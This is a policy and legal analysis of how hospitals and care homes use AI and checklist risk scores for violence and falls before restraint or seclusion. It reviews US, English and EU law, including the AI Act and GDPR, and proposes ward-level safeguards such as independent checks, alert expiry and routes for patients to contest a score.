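Omnilert detects objects, so a reviewer could show that its alert was wrong by looking at the camera image. A risk alert in care is a forecast about a person, and no image can prove it false. A patient whom a nurse finds calm may still become violent that evening. Staff may therefore find it harder to dismiss a forecast than the safety team found it to dismiss an alert about a crisp packet.

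The armed officers expected a gun and had never met the pupils, whereas ward staff usually know the patient and have other ways to respond. The case does not show how often a false alert leads to restraint in a hospital.

The communication failure could happen on a ward, though. A nurse might independently check on a flagged patient, find that he was shouting because of pain, and treat it. If the score in his record stays high and the nurse's finding isn't passed on, a temporary worker on the next shift may see only "high risk" and call security when he raises his voice.

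## Laws and official guidance

Two bodies of law apply when staff restrain someone after a risk alert. Restraint law sets conditions for holding, strapping, sedating or secluding a person. Laws on AI, personal data, discrimination and medical devices set duties for organisations that build or use prediction software. Legislators wrote the two separately, and few rules cover how staff should use a prediction when deciding whether to restrain someone.

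### The US hospital rule

The US hospital rule gives patients a right to be free from restraint or seclusion that staff impose as coercion, discipline, convenience or retaliation. Staff must also meet the two conditions described earlier: an immediate threat to someone's physical safety, and a finding that less restrictive measures are ineffective. The current text in the eCFR adds further requirements:

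- A doctor or other licensed practitioner responsible for the patient must order the restraint or seclusion.
- Nobody may write that order as a standing order or for use "as needed".
- Staff must use the least restrictive method that will be effective and end it at the earliest possible time.
- For violent or self-destructive behaviour, an order lasts up to four hours for adults, two hours for children aged 9 to 17 and one hour for younger children. After 24 hours of renewals, a practitioner must see the patient before writing a new order.
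- For the same kind of behaviour, a doctor, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must see the patient face to face within an hour of the start. They must evaluate the patient's situation, reaction and condition, and whether to continue.

A high score alone cannot satisfy this rule, because it is not evidence of immediate danger. The ban on standing orders also limits how far a hospital can automate its response. The Dutch protocol required isolation at the highest BVC score. A US hospital that copied it would come very close to using a standing order.

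The rule is weaker on how staff should reach their conclusions. They must determine that gentler measures are ineffective, but the rule does not require them to try those measures first or specify what evidence they need. A nurse could decide that talking would fail mainly because the risk score was high. The phrase "individualized assessment" appears only in the list of topics for staff training. The required face-to-face evaluation can take place up to an hour after the restraint begins, so it can shorten an unnecessary restraint but not prevent it.

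Patients restrained to prevent falls have less protection because the four-hour limit and the one-hour evaluation do not apply to them. Hospital policy determines how often a practitioner renews the order. The definition of restraint also excludes methods that protect a patient from falling out of bed. Staff who raise the bed rails after a fall alert may therefore think the rule does not apply, even if the rails also stop the patient from getting up when he wants to.

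### Nursing homes and movement alarms

US nursing homes may not restrain residents for discipline or convenience, and a restraint must be necessary to treat a medical symptom. The *Appendix PP State Operations Manual*, which contains the federal guidance for inspectors, defines a medical symptom as an indication or characteristic of a physical or psychological condition. Convenience covers any action that changes a resident's behaviour so that they need less effort or care from staff, when this is not in their best interest. Homes must also keep re-evaluating whether a physical restraint is needed.

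A high fall-risk score is not a medical symptom, though it may reflect symptoms such as confusion or weakness. Staff would still have to identify the symptom and explain how a restraint treats it. That is hard to do for a belt, which does not strengthen weak legs and may weaken them further. Strapping high-scoring residents into chairs because a home has too few staff to watch them comes close to the definition of convenience.

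The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the public insurance programmes, also treats movement alarms as a possible restraint. Under CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), inspectors should begin a restraint review if they see a position-change alarm, which alerts staff when a resident moves. Such an alarm can restrict movement without holding anyone down, because a resident may keep still to avoid setting it off.

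An earlier memo to inspectors, CMS's *Advance Guidance for Appendix PP*, states that the evidence does not support alarms as an effective way to prevent falls and that alarms may harm residents. In the hospital trials, too, alarms had little or no measurable benefit. The definition of a position-change alarm also covers newer sensors that use AI to detect when a resident is about to get up. A nursing home that installed these sensors could therefore face questions about restraint even if its staff never used a belt.

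### England's Use of Force Act

Parliament passed the *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018* after the death of Olaseni (Seni) Lewis, a young Black man on whom staff and police had used force in a mental health unit. The Act covers physical, mechanical and chemical restraint, seclusion and longer-term segregation. Since 31 March 2022, each organisation that runs a mental health unit has had to appoint a senior "responsible person". It must also publish a policy for reducing force, train staff, inform patients of their rights and keep records.

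The Act does not define when staff may use force. Staff must look to other law and to the government's statutory guidance, *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018* (2021). Under the guidance, force must be necessary, proportionate, the least restrictive option and a last resort. The guidance also quotes the code of practice for detained patients, which describes restrictive interventions as a way to take control of "a dangerous situation where there is a real possibility of harm". Staff must have regard to the guidance, and courts will examine their reasons if they depart from it.

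If four in ten high scores precede violence, as the Danish BVC figures suggest, a high score establishes a real possibility of harm. But it does not establish that the situation is dangerous now, or that force is the least restrictive option. The code's definition of seclusion requires "severe behavioural disturbance" that staff need to contain immediately, which a calm patient with a high score does not show.

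Repeated scores could carry more weight in decisions about long-term segregation, in which staff keep a patient apart from others on the ward. The code allows this only when a "sustained risk of harm" is a constant feature of how the patient presents. Weeks of high scores may look like proof of such a risk, even if the program is repeating the same mistake because of a fixed detail in the patient's record, such as arrival with the police. The code requires a review by staff from several professions and a representative of the body that pays for the patient's care, but this protects the patient only if the reviewers look beyond the scores.

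The Act does not apply in care homes or in emergency departments, where a model like Yale's would operate. There, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 often governs the restraint of people who cannot make the relevant decision themselves. Staff must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A fall-risk score is relevant evidence because it bears on likelihood, but a care home would still need to explain why nothing gentler would work.

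### How the EU would classify a ward model

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only machine-based systems that infer outputs from data. This excludes paper checklists, and probably also a spreadsheet that only adds up seven DASA items. A random forest trained on nursing notes is an AI system, but it is high-risk only if it falls into one of two groups.

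One group of high-risk AI covers regulated products that an outside body must assess, and AI that serves as a safety component of such products. Medical devices are regulated products, and according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), all but the simplest class need an outside assessment. A model that predicts violence would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if it qualifies as medical device software.

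A model that predicts violence less clearly qualifies as a medical device. European law defines a medical device by its medical purpose, such as predicting or treating disease, and violence is not a disease. A model sold for planning psychiatric treatment has a medical purpose, but the same model sold for protecting staff may not. Whether patients get the Act's protection could therefore depend on how the developer describes the model.

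Fall sensors may be part of a regulated product such as a hospital bed. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function. It also counts false positives as a possible malfunction and psychological trauma as a possible harm, so a developer who considers only missed falls would overlook part of the risk.

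The other group is a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. It includes AI for triaging emergency patients, and the draft guidelines give the example of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department. The list would probably include an agitation model that changes the order in which staff see patients. It is less clear whether it includes a model that only shows a warning beside a patient's name. The list also includes systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which covers physical and behavioural characteristics. This could include a camera that predicts an attack from how a patient moves, but would not include a program that makes the same prediction from written notes.

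A model can belong to both groups, in which case both sets of duties apply. The differences between them matter to patients:

| | Medical devices and their safety components | Uses listed in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, logs and incident reports | Required | Required |
| Telling people that the system is used on them | Not required by this Act | Required if it makes or assists decisions about people |
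| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before first use | Not required by this Act | Required of public bodies and private providers of public services |

The law imposes fewer duties towards the patient for a psychiatric ward model that is high-risk only as a medical device than for an emergency triage tool, although the patient on a locked ward may have much more to lose.

### Dates and systems already in use

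The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted in July 2026. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains that the technical standards developers need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

Until December 2027, no hospital has to follow the Act's high-risk duties. Hospitals that use AI must already take steps to help their staff understand it. The July amendment softened this duty, which had required hospitals to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI.

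Software already in use when the new duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private clinic could keep using an old model indefinitely. Models usually need retraining as patients and records change, and regulators will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, clinics will have a reason not to retrain an outdated model, because they would lose the exemption.

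### Duties of human oversight

Once the duties apply, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A temporary worker who receives alerts at night but has no authority to disregard them would not meet that standard.

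The Act's requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, since clinicians in experiments followed wrong advice even after recording their own judgement. A hospital might meet it with a training session and an on-screen warning, without testing whether nurses reject false alerts.

The Act has a much stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although some police and border uses are exempt. The Act has no such rule for predictions that a patient will become violent. Two people could not verify a prediction in the same way, but they could at least verify the patient's present condition.

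Developers must also examine their assumptions about what their data measure, so a team that uses restraint orders as its outcome label should have to explain why those orders represent agitation. They must state the model's expected accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If a system continues to learn in use, they must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. This wording may not cover a model that a hospital retrains from time to time, although retraining on new restraint orders can create the same loop.

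Hospitals must also report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health that a malfunction causes directly or indirectly, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A death in restraint after a false alert could qualify, but only if someone notices that the alert played a part.

### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Seclusion plainly has a significant effect. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but decisions that use health data generally need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A detained patient is poorly placed to give free consent.

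In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened the kind of defence in which a hospital argues that a nurse, not the software, makes the decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had calculated the probability that a person would repay a debt. A bank then refused the person a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR because it did not make the final decision, while the bank might be unable to explain the score.

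By analogy, a violence score could count as an automated decision if staff nearly always seclude the patients it flags. A protocol that made isolation compulsory above a certain score might well qualify, but the Dutch pilot would not, because nurses ignored the scores. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another to decide on a contract, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a hospital, especially one that runs its own model.

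The ruling has an advantage over the AI Act's oversight duties because its test depends on what people do with a score rather than on whether they have the power to reject it. A hospital would need records of how often its staff act against alerts to show that they do not draw strongly on them. The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 in its own law with rules that apply a similar test, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

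### US rules on prediction tools

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but federal law covers two parts of the problem. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in federally funded health care. The definition includes non-automated tools, so the rule covers the BVC and the DASA as well as software. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

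A psychiatric diagnosis can be a measure of disability, so this duty should apply to most models that predict violence. But arrival with the police and unstable housing, which were linked to false alerts in Toronto, are not among the listed inputs. A hospital that checks only for those inputs could miss them, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The other part is medical device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Under a 2016 statute, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device and needs no FDA review. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A program that gives a nurse a score without reasons would have difficulty meeting this condition. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient towards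 software that offers a single recommendation, but the condition remains in the statute.

As in Europe, a developer might argue that predicting violence is not a medical purpose. A nurse can review the basis for a score without seeing the patient, so this review is not an independent check.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies, that rules of this kind can do harm. In Green's view, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they override it in inconsistent or biased ways. The policies still make a flawed system seem safe to adopt, because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker gets the blame instead of those who built or bought the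 system.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital, for example, would have to test whether nurses can recognise false alerts before it starts using the software. The AI Act requires developers to test the system but does not explicitly require anyone to test staff in this way.

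There are good replies to parts of this argument. Workers at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline rejected many wrong scores, though they were worse at correcting those that were too high. The AI Act also combines oversight with duties on data, accuracy and incident reports, so it depends less on front-line staff than many of the policies Green criticises.

A ward cannot remove the human either, since restraint usually requires people to carry it out. The realistic alternative to badly supervised alerts is no alerts. Green's argument is therefore strongest as a condition for buying the software. If a hospital justifies a model whose alerts are mostly false by saying that nurses will ignore the false ones, it should have to show that they do.

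### What neither body of law requires

None of these laws expressly requires staff to record that an alert preceded a restraint. US hospitals must document the patient's behaviour and condition, the alternatives they attempted, the intervention, the patient's response and the one-hour evaluation. England's Act lists 16 items, including the reason for using force and any efforts to avoid it. A nurse could choose to mention a score in these records. The English list includes the date and duration of the force but not the time it began, so a record with only the listed items would not show whether an alert on the same day came first.

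The AI Act requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did, not how staff responded. English mental health units must keep their records of force for three years. If a European hospital kept restraint records that long but deleted its logs after six months, a later investigator could find the record of a restraint but no record of any alert that came before it.

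There is no general duty to see the patient between the alert and the restraint, or to tell him afterwards that a score influenced the decision. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a system's role in significant decisions about them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. A patient on an ordinary psychiatric ward may not have that right, and he is unlikely to ask for an explanation if he does not know the score exists.

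Hospitals do not have to publish how many restraints follow risk alerts. England's annual statistics on the use of force in mental health units are broken down by type of force and by patients' characteristics, including race, but not by whether staff had received a high risk score beforehand.

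## Safeguards before acting on an alert

The law leaves hospitals much freedom over how staff respond to a risk alert, so each hospital has to set its own rules. One possible rule would allow staff to respond to an alert only by going to see the patient. A looser rule would let them treat the alert as one factor in deciding whether to use force. Some critics want hospitals to stop using risk scores for such decisions.

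### Three positions on the use of scores

Wong and colleagues want staff to use their emergency department model to reach patients early, build rapport and attempt de-escalation, so that fewer patients need restraint or sedation later. Two psychiatric emergency units in Malmö, Sweden, have tried to make this idea routine. For *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening* (2026), Lindkvist, Håkansson and Garpenhag interviewed two developers of the routine and four staff members. The units screen new patients with a short form, the V-RISK-10. The result helps staff decide whether to assess a patient further with the BVC and whether to take preventive measures, such as adapting the surroundings. The developers knew that forecasts of violence are uncertain, so they avoided tying the result to any repressive measure.

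The best argument for letting alerts prompt only visits is that a false alert then does little harm. Some evidence from suicide prevention also suggests that contact prompted by a score can help. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* (2026) describes a US programme that uses machine learning to find the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk. Staff respond with outreach, safety planning and closer monitoring, and documented suicide attempts fell by 5% after adjustment. These veterans were mostly outpatients, not people on a locked ward.

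Staff may not follow this rule. One Malmö employee feared that colleagues would turn to coercion sooner after a high result. Another described how a nurse might enter the room already "wound up" and provoke behaviour "that wasn't there to begin with". There were only six volunteers, and all the staff among them favoured the screening, so their accounts cannot establish how often this happens.

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) defend a broader role for predictions in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*. Their argument covers psychiatry in general and does not address violence scores on wards. They argue that clinicians should weigh a program's output alongside their professional judgement and the patient's own account, without assuming that the output outranks either. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* (2018) similarly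 argues that a high-risk result should not extend the detention of an offender with psychosis unless other clinical evidence supports it.

The argument for this position is that people make worse decisions when they ignore relevant information. Psychiatric Times cites a study of nearly 90,000 patients in which clinicians' estimates of suicide risk in emergency departments had an AUC of only 0.60. Adding a model raised it to 0.76. A nurse who hears a threat might likewise benefit from a summary of a long record she has had no time to read.

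Calling a risk score "one factor" in the decision does not limit how much weight staff give it. The same fact, such as arrival with the police, can also count twice, once in the nurse's judgement and once in the score. The score changes the decision only when the other evidence leaves it close, so if staff may use a high score as a reason for force, they will restrain some people in close cases whom they would otherwise have left alone.

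Ryan, Nielssen and colleagues (2010), in *Clinical decisions in psychiatry should not be based on risk assessment*, reject risk categories as a basis for care. They compare such categories to car insurance, in which customers in a high-risk group pay more whether or not they ever crash. In their example, a well-studied violence tool rated 55 of 157 psychiatric patients as high risk. Over 20 weeks, 19 of the 55 were violent and 36 were not. If the rating had guided care, those 36 would have faced longer detention, more medication and closer supervision that prevented no violence. Nine of the 102 patients rated low risk were violent, and people in that group could miss treatment they need. The share of false alarms is far higher for rare events. With the same accuracy, services would have to label about 4,100 patients with schizophrenia as high risk to include one who would commit homicide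 within a year.

Ryan, Nielssen and colleagues would base involuntary treatment on whether a person has the mental capacity to decide about it. Large (2013), in *Does the emphasis on risk in psychiatry serve the interests of patients*, similarly wants services to consider people's wishes, capacities and best interests instead of trying to anticipate harm. Italy, Spain and Sweden have already left dangerousness out of their criteria for involuntary admission, according to Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk assessment*.

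*Digital Futures in Mind*, a report on technology in mental health care, calls for an "immediate cessation" of data-driven interventions that significantly affect people's lives and that services impose without free and informed consent (*What Recommendations Does the Report Make?*). The recommendation does not mention scores that predict violence on wards, but it would cover a score that could lead to seclusion unless the patient had given that consent.

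The insurance argument is strong when a high score leads to restrictions, but much weaker when it leads to a visit, because the 36 patients would then have faced only a conversation. Capacity cannot settle every case either, since a man swinging a chair may fully understand what he is doing. Abolishing scores would not stop staff from judging who is dangerous. The Malmö employees thought staff had always made such judgements, and one valued the form because it kept colleagues from "shooting from the hip".

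For alerts that cover the next day, the visit-only rule has the strongest justification, because a decision to use force depends on present danger. If a hospital finds that staff cannot keep scores out of those decisions, it should stop showing them the scores.

### What makes a check independent

A visit protects the patient only if the person making it can reach a different conclusion from the program. To do so, they need to look for facts that may not be in the record the program used, such as a toothache or a quarrel at breakfast.

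The program's explanation of a score is not a sufficient safeguard. Some programs list the factors behind a score, but McCradden and colleagues warn that current methods cannot guarantee that these factors explain the prediction for a particular patient rather than the model's behaviour in general. Errors in these explanations are also harder to spot in psychiatry. A doctor can see that an explanation is wrong if the program highlights a patient's shoulder as evidence of a collapsed lung. But when a program attributes a high suicide risk to "history of suicidality", the history may be real and still have nothing to do with how the patient feels today, and "history of aggression" poses the same problem.

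The person checking an alert should also form her view of the patient before she learns the score. This is difficult if the alert is her reason for seeing the patient. On a ward that gets scores once a day, nurses could see every patient first and open the scores afterwards. In an emergency department, a coordinator could send a nurse to several patients, only some of whom the program has flagged, without telling her which. The person checking needs to be free to disagree with the alert. Many busy people will accept an alert if that takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call.

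The emergency department in the earlier example had 80 true flags and 495 false ones in 10,000 visits. Suppose a nurse checks every flagged patient independently, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. She confirms 0.85 × 80 = 68 true flags and 0.10 × 495 ≈ 50 false ones. Another nurse accepts 60% of the alerts without checking them and checks the other 40% equally well. She confirms 80 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85) ≈ 75 true flags and 495 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) ≈ 317 false ones.

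| | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right | True flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0 |
| Independent check | 68 | 50 | 58% | 12 |
| Deferential check | 75 | 317 | 19% | 5 |

The deferential check is hardly better than none. With the independent check, staff drop the flags of 12 patients who will become violent, compared with about 5 under the deferential check. But they also wrongly confirm 267 fewer people, or about 37 fewer for each additional true flag they drop. This makes the independent check the better choice if a confirmed flag could lead to force, provided that staff keep an ordinary watch on the patients whose flags they drop.

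These figures are invented, and they assume that the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If both overrate the risk from people who arrive with the police, she will misjudge falsely flagged patients more often than calm patients in general. If her specificity among falsely flagged patients were only 70%, she would confirm about 149 false flags, and only 31% of confirmed flags would be right. Even if the mistakes are unrelated and 58% of confirmed flags are right, about four in ten are wrong, so confirmation justifies closer attention but not restraint.

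### From the alert to a decision

*From De-escalation to Restraint* (2026) reports that emergency clinicians have no widely adopted pathway for assessing and managing agitation. Most institutions combine individual judgement with local tools and teams. The steps below suit an alert covering the coming hours or day. "Tested" means researchers have compared care with and without the step, "inferred" means evidence on a related question supports it, and "untested" means neither applies.

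1. Observe before opening the score (inferred). The nurse spends a few minutes near the patient and notes what she sees, with the time. "Pacing, muttering, steps aside when asked" is more useful than "agitated". In experiments, a recorded first judgement did not stop people from abandoning it, but it does let a reviewer see whether the score changed the nurse's mind.

2. Look for a cause (inferred). Pain, low blood sugar, alcohol withdrawal, a full bladder or a noisy room can all make someone irritable. So can delirium, which is sudden confusion caused by illness or drugs. *How are agitated patients dealt with in internal medicine departments?* (2024) cites a Portuguese study in which 53% of patients with delirium on medical wards were in physical restraints. Straps treat none of these causes.

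3. Ask the person (inferred). McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who has agreed to let an app monitor his social media. After a day of bad news he posts a joke about jumping off the balcony, and the app alerts his psychiatrist. He explains that he is not suicidal, but the psychiatrist starts the process for a compulsory evaluation anyway. They call this "testimonial injustice", meaning that someone gives a person's word less credit than it deserves. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that data from people's devices could make psychiatry's tendency to dismiss patients' accounts worse. A denial does not prove that a patient is safe. But if his account and the score conflict, the nurse should find out why before anyone decides that he is unreliable.

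4. Try de-escalation (tested, but the evidence is weak). It is the first-line policy on UK mental health wards, although *De-Escalation in United Kingdom Inpatient Mental Health Care* (2026) describes its use as inconsistent. In the study of internal medicine departments, staff tried verbal de-escalation with 20% of agitated patients and restrained 42%. The same article cites a 2017 Cochrane review that found no support for verbal de-escalation in randomised trials, and another review that found it might reduce aggression and restraint. Aggression also fell in the Melbourne trial when nurses spent more time talking to patients. An attempt that fails usually costs only a few minutes, so the weak evidence is a poor reason to skip it.

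5. Involve a second assessor (untested for restraint). The second person should see the patient before hearing the score or the first nurse's opinion. If two nurses like the independent one above had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, they would confirm about 58 true flags and only 5 false ones, so 92% would be right. They would also drop 22 true flags. Colleagues who share the same ward and the same prejudices will do less well than this. If they disagree and nobody is in danger, staff can choose the gentler response and look again soon.

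6. Restrain only for present danger (inferred). This is already close to the legal test in many places. Staff can ask whether what they see now would justify holding this person if no score existed. If not, the score does not justify it either.

7. Record the alert and the reasons (untested). The record should include when the alert arrived, who had seen it, what the nurse observed, what staff tried, and why they did or did not use restraint. Her findings should also appear beside the score, so that the next shift does not see only "high risk".

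8. Review the decision afterwards (untested for alerts). Di Lorenzo and colleagues stress the importance of debriefing both the patient and the team after an incident. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Personalized Aggression Risk Prediction* (2022) recommends reviewing any care plan that relies on AI predictions, so that patients do not suffer unnecessary seclusion. Managers should review a sample of ignored alerts as well as restraints, or staff will learn that only one kind of mistake gets them into trouble.

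Accounts from people who have been restrained give some support for talking to patients first. The National Elf Service's *Psychological safety on mental health wards* summarises research in which patients experienced restraint as a default reaction, with little attempt to calm the situation. They felt safer when staff spoke to them before using a restrictive measure.

### When there is no time

If a patient is already hitting someone, staff have to act on what they see and stop him, whatever his risk score. They call for help, move other people away, and use no more force than it takes to end the attack. The remaining steps follow as soon as possible. Someone who was not in the struggle should look for a cause, speak to the patient and decide whether staff can let go of him.

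Very few alerts arrive during an attack. If a ward receives a 24-hour forecast at 1 p.m., a nurse can usually see the patient by 2 p.m. If nobody goes and he is throwing chairs at 6 p.m., staff may have no choice but to hold him, but whoever reviews the incident should ask why no one visited him in the five hours after the alert.

The situation is harder when a nurse hears shouting from the room of a patient with a high score. Taking a colleague is sensible, but a crowd at the door can make things worse, which worried some of those interviewed in Malmö. One person should talk to the patient while the other keeps back, and there is time for this if staff have time to prepare an injection.

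Fall alerts need a shorter procedure. When a sensor detects that a patient is getting up, the nurse should go to him at once, ask where he wants to go and help him get there. She can do this without a second opinion, but she needs to follow the full procedure before using a belt, or bed rails that keep him from leaving the bed.

### Safeguards before a hospital introduces alerts

Good ward procedures cannot make up for a program that does not work on that ward. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014) argue in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* that violence risk assessment should meet the same ethical standards as other medical interventions, such as X-rays. The table lists what this could mean for alerts.

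| Safeguard | Minimum requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Silent testing | The program scores current patients, but staff do not see the scores | Inferred |
| Local thresholds | The hospital sets the alert level from its own results and the planned response | Inferred |
| Error audits | The hospital compares false alerts and missed events between groups of patients | Tested for finding gaps, untested for preventing restraint |
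| Expiry | The alert disappears when its forecast period ends | Untested |
| Disclosure | Staff tell patients about the program and what a score can lead to | Untested |
| A way to contest | Patients can have errors corrected the same day and get a later review | Untested |

Silent testing reveals problems that old records can hide, such as notes that staff enter hours late. It is also the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before staff start acting on alerts. After that, a correct alert will look false if staff prevent the incident it predicted, an effect that *Better safe than sorry* (2025) also notes for a paper screening tool. The test has to be long enough to give a precise estimate. In the example above, the department would need about 500 flags, or some 9,000 visits, to estimate the share of correct alerts to within three percentage points. It would need about 90,000 visits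 to be as precise for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

Published figures are a risky basis for a threshold. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a meta-analysis, lists the Dutch model's sensitivity at two hospitals as 92.5% and 92.9%, and its specificity as 24.8% and 13.4%. The labels appear to be swapped. Menger and colleagues report that at the Rotterdam hospital, the imported model flagged 33 violent admissions, about 13% of the total. A manager who relied on the meta-analysis would expect the model to flag nearly all violent admissions, when it actually misses most of them.

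The right threshold also depends on how staff will respond to an alert. The threshold of 0.60 to 0.70 that Wong and colleagues suggest for the Yale model avoids nearly all false alerts but misses most events. If staff will only go to see the patient, 0.10 looks better. At that threshold, a department with 200 visits a day would have about three flagged patients a day.

For audits, Putica, Khanna and colleagues (2025) propose in *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health* that services choose their fairness measures and the largest acceptable gaps between groups before they start using a model. Otherwise, a hospital that has already paid for a model will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds. Their framework draws on 83 studies, but they have not tested whether it prevents harm. A hospital also needs to decide what to do if a model fails an audit. If false alerts are too common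 in one group, it should be able to switch the model off for everyone while the developer works on it.

Alerts should expire because old scores can stay attached to patients after their condition changes. The Malmö staff regarded a screening result as valid only for the current stay, but one worried that a score from a time when a patient was very ill "sticks to them". The registration code made this worse because it was named "Danger assessment", which sounds like a judgment of the person. Expired alerts should disappear from the screen but remain in a log so that investigators can find them.

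The Malmö units could screen patients without their knowledge, although patients could read the result in their records later. Telling someone during a crisis that a computer program has rated him dangerous is likely to go badly. Staff could explain the program at a calmer moment and ask what usually upsets him and what helps. Lindkvist and colleagues suggest including patients' own views of their risk in the screening, which might also make it more acceptable to them.

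Patients may want to opt out of automated risk prediction. *Ability to Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making*, part of *Digital Futures in Mind*, warns that services may record people who opt out as non-compliant. On a psychiatric ward, this could raise a patient's risk score, because "unwillingness to follow directions" is an item on the DASA checklist. Staff should therefore not count a refusal on the checklist or enter it in the program's data.

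A patient can show that a fact behind a forecast is wrong, for example that the record attributes another man's assault to him, even though he cannot prove the forecast itself false. Psychiatric Times reports that up to 21% of records contain errors. *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law* (Gooding and Maker, 2024) adds that people may find it hard to challenge how a program weighs changing facts about their lives, because the weighting can be obscure. A patient should therefore be able to ask for a fresh assessment as well as a correction.

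*Human Review of Automated Decision*, also from *Digital Futures in Mind*, supports a right to human review after a decision but stresses that this right does not justify using the system. A patient in seclusion cannot wait a month for a review. Someone who took no part in the decision should see him the same day, hear his objection and have the authority to end the seclusion. An advocate could request the review if the patient is too ill, sedated or frightened to do so himself.
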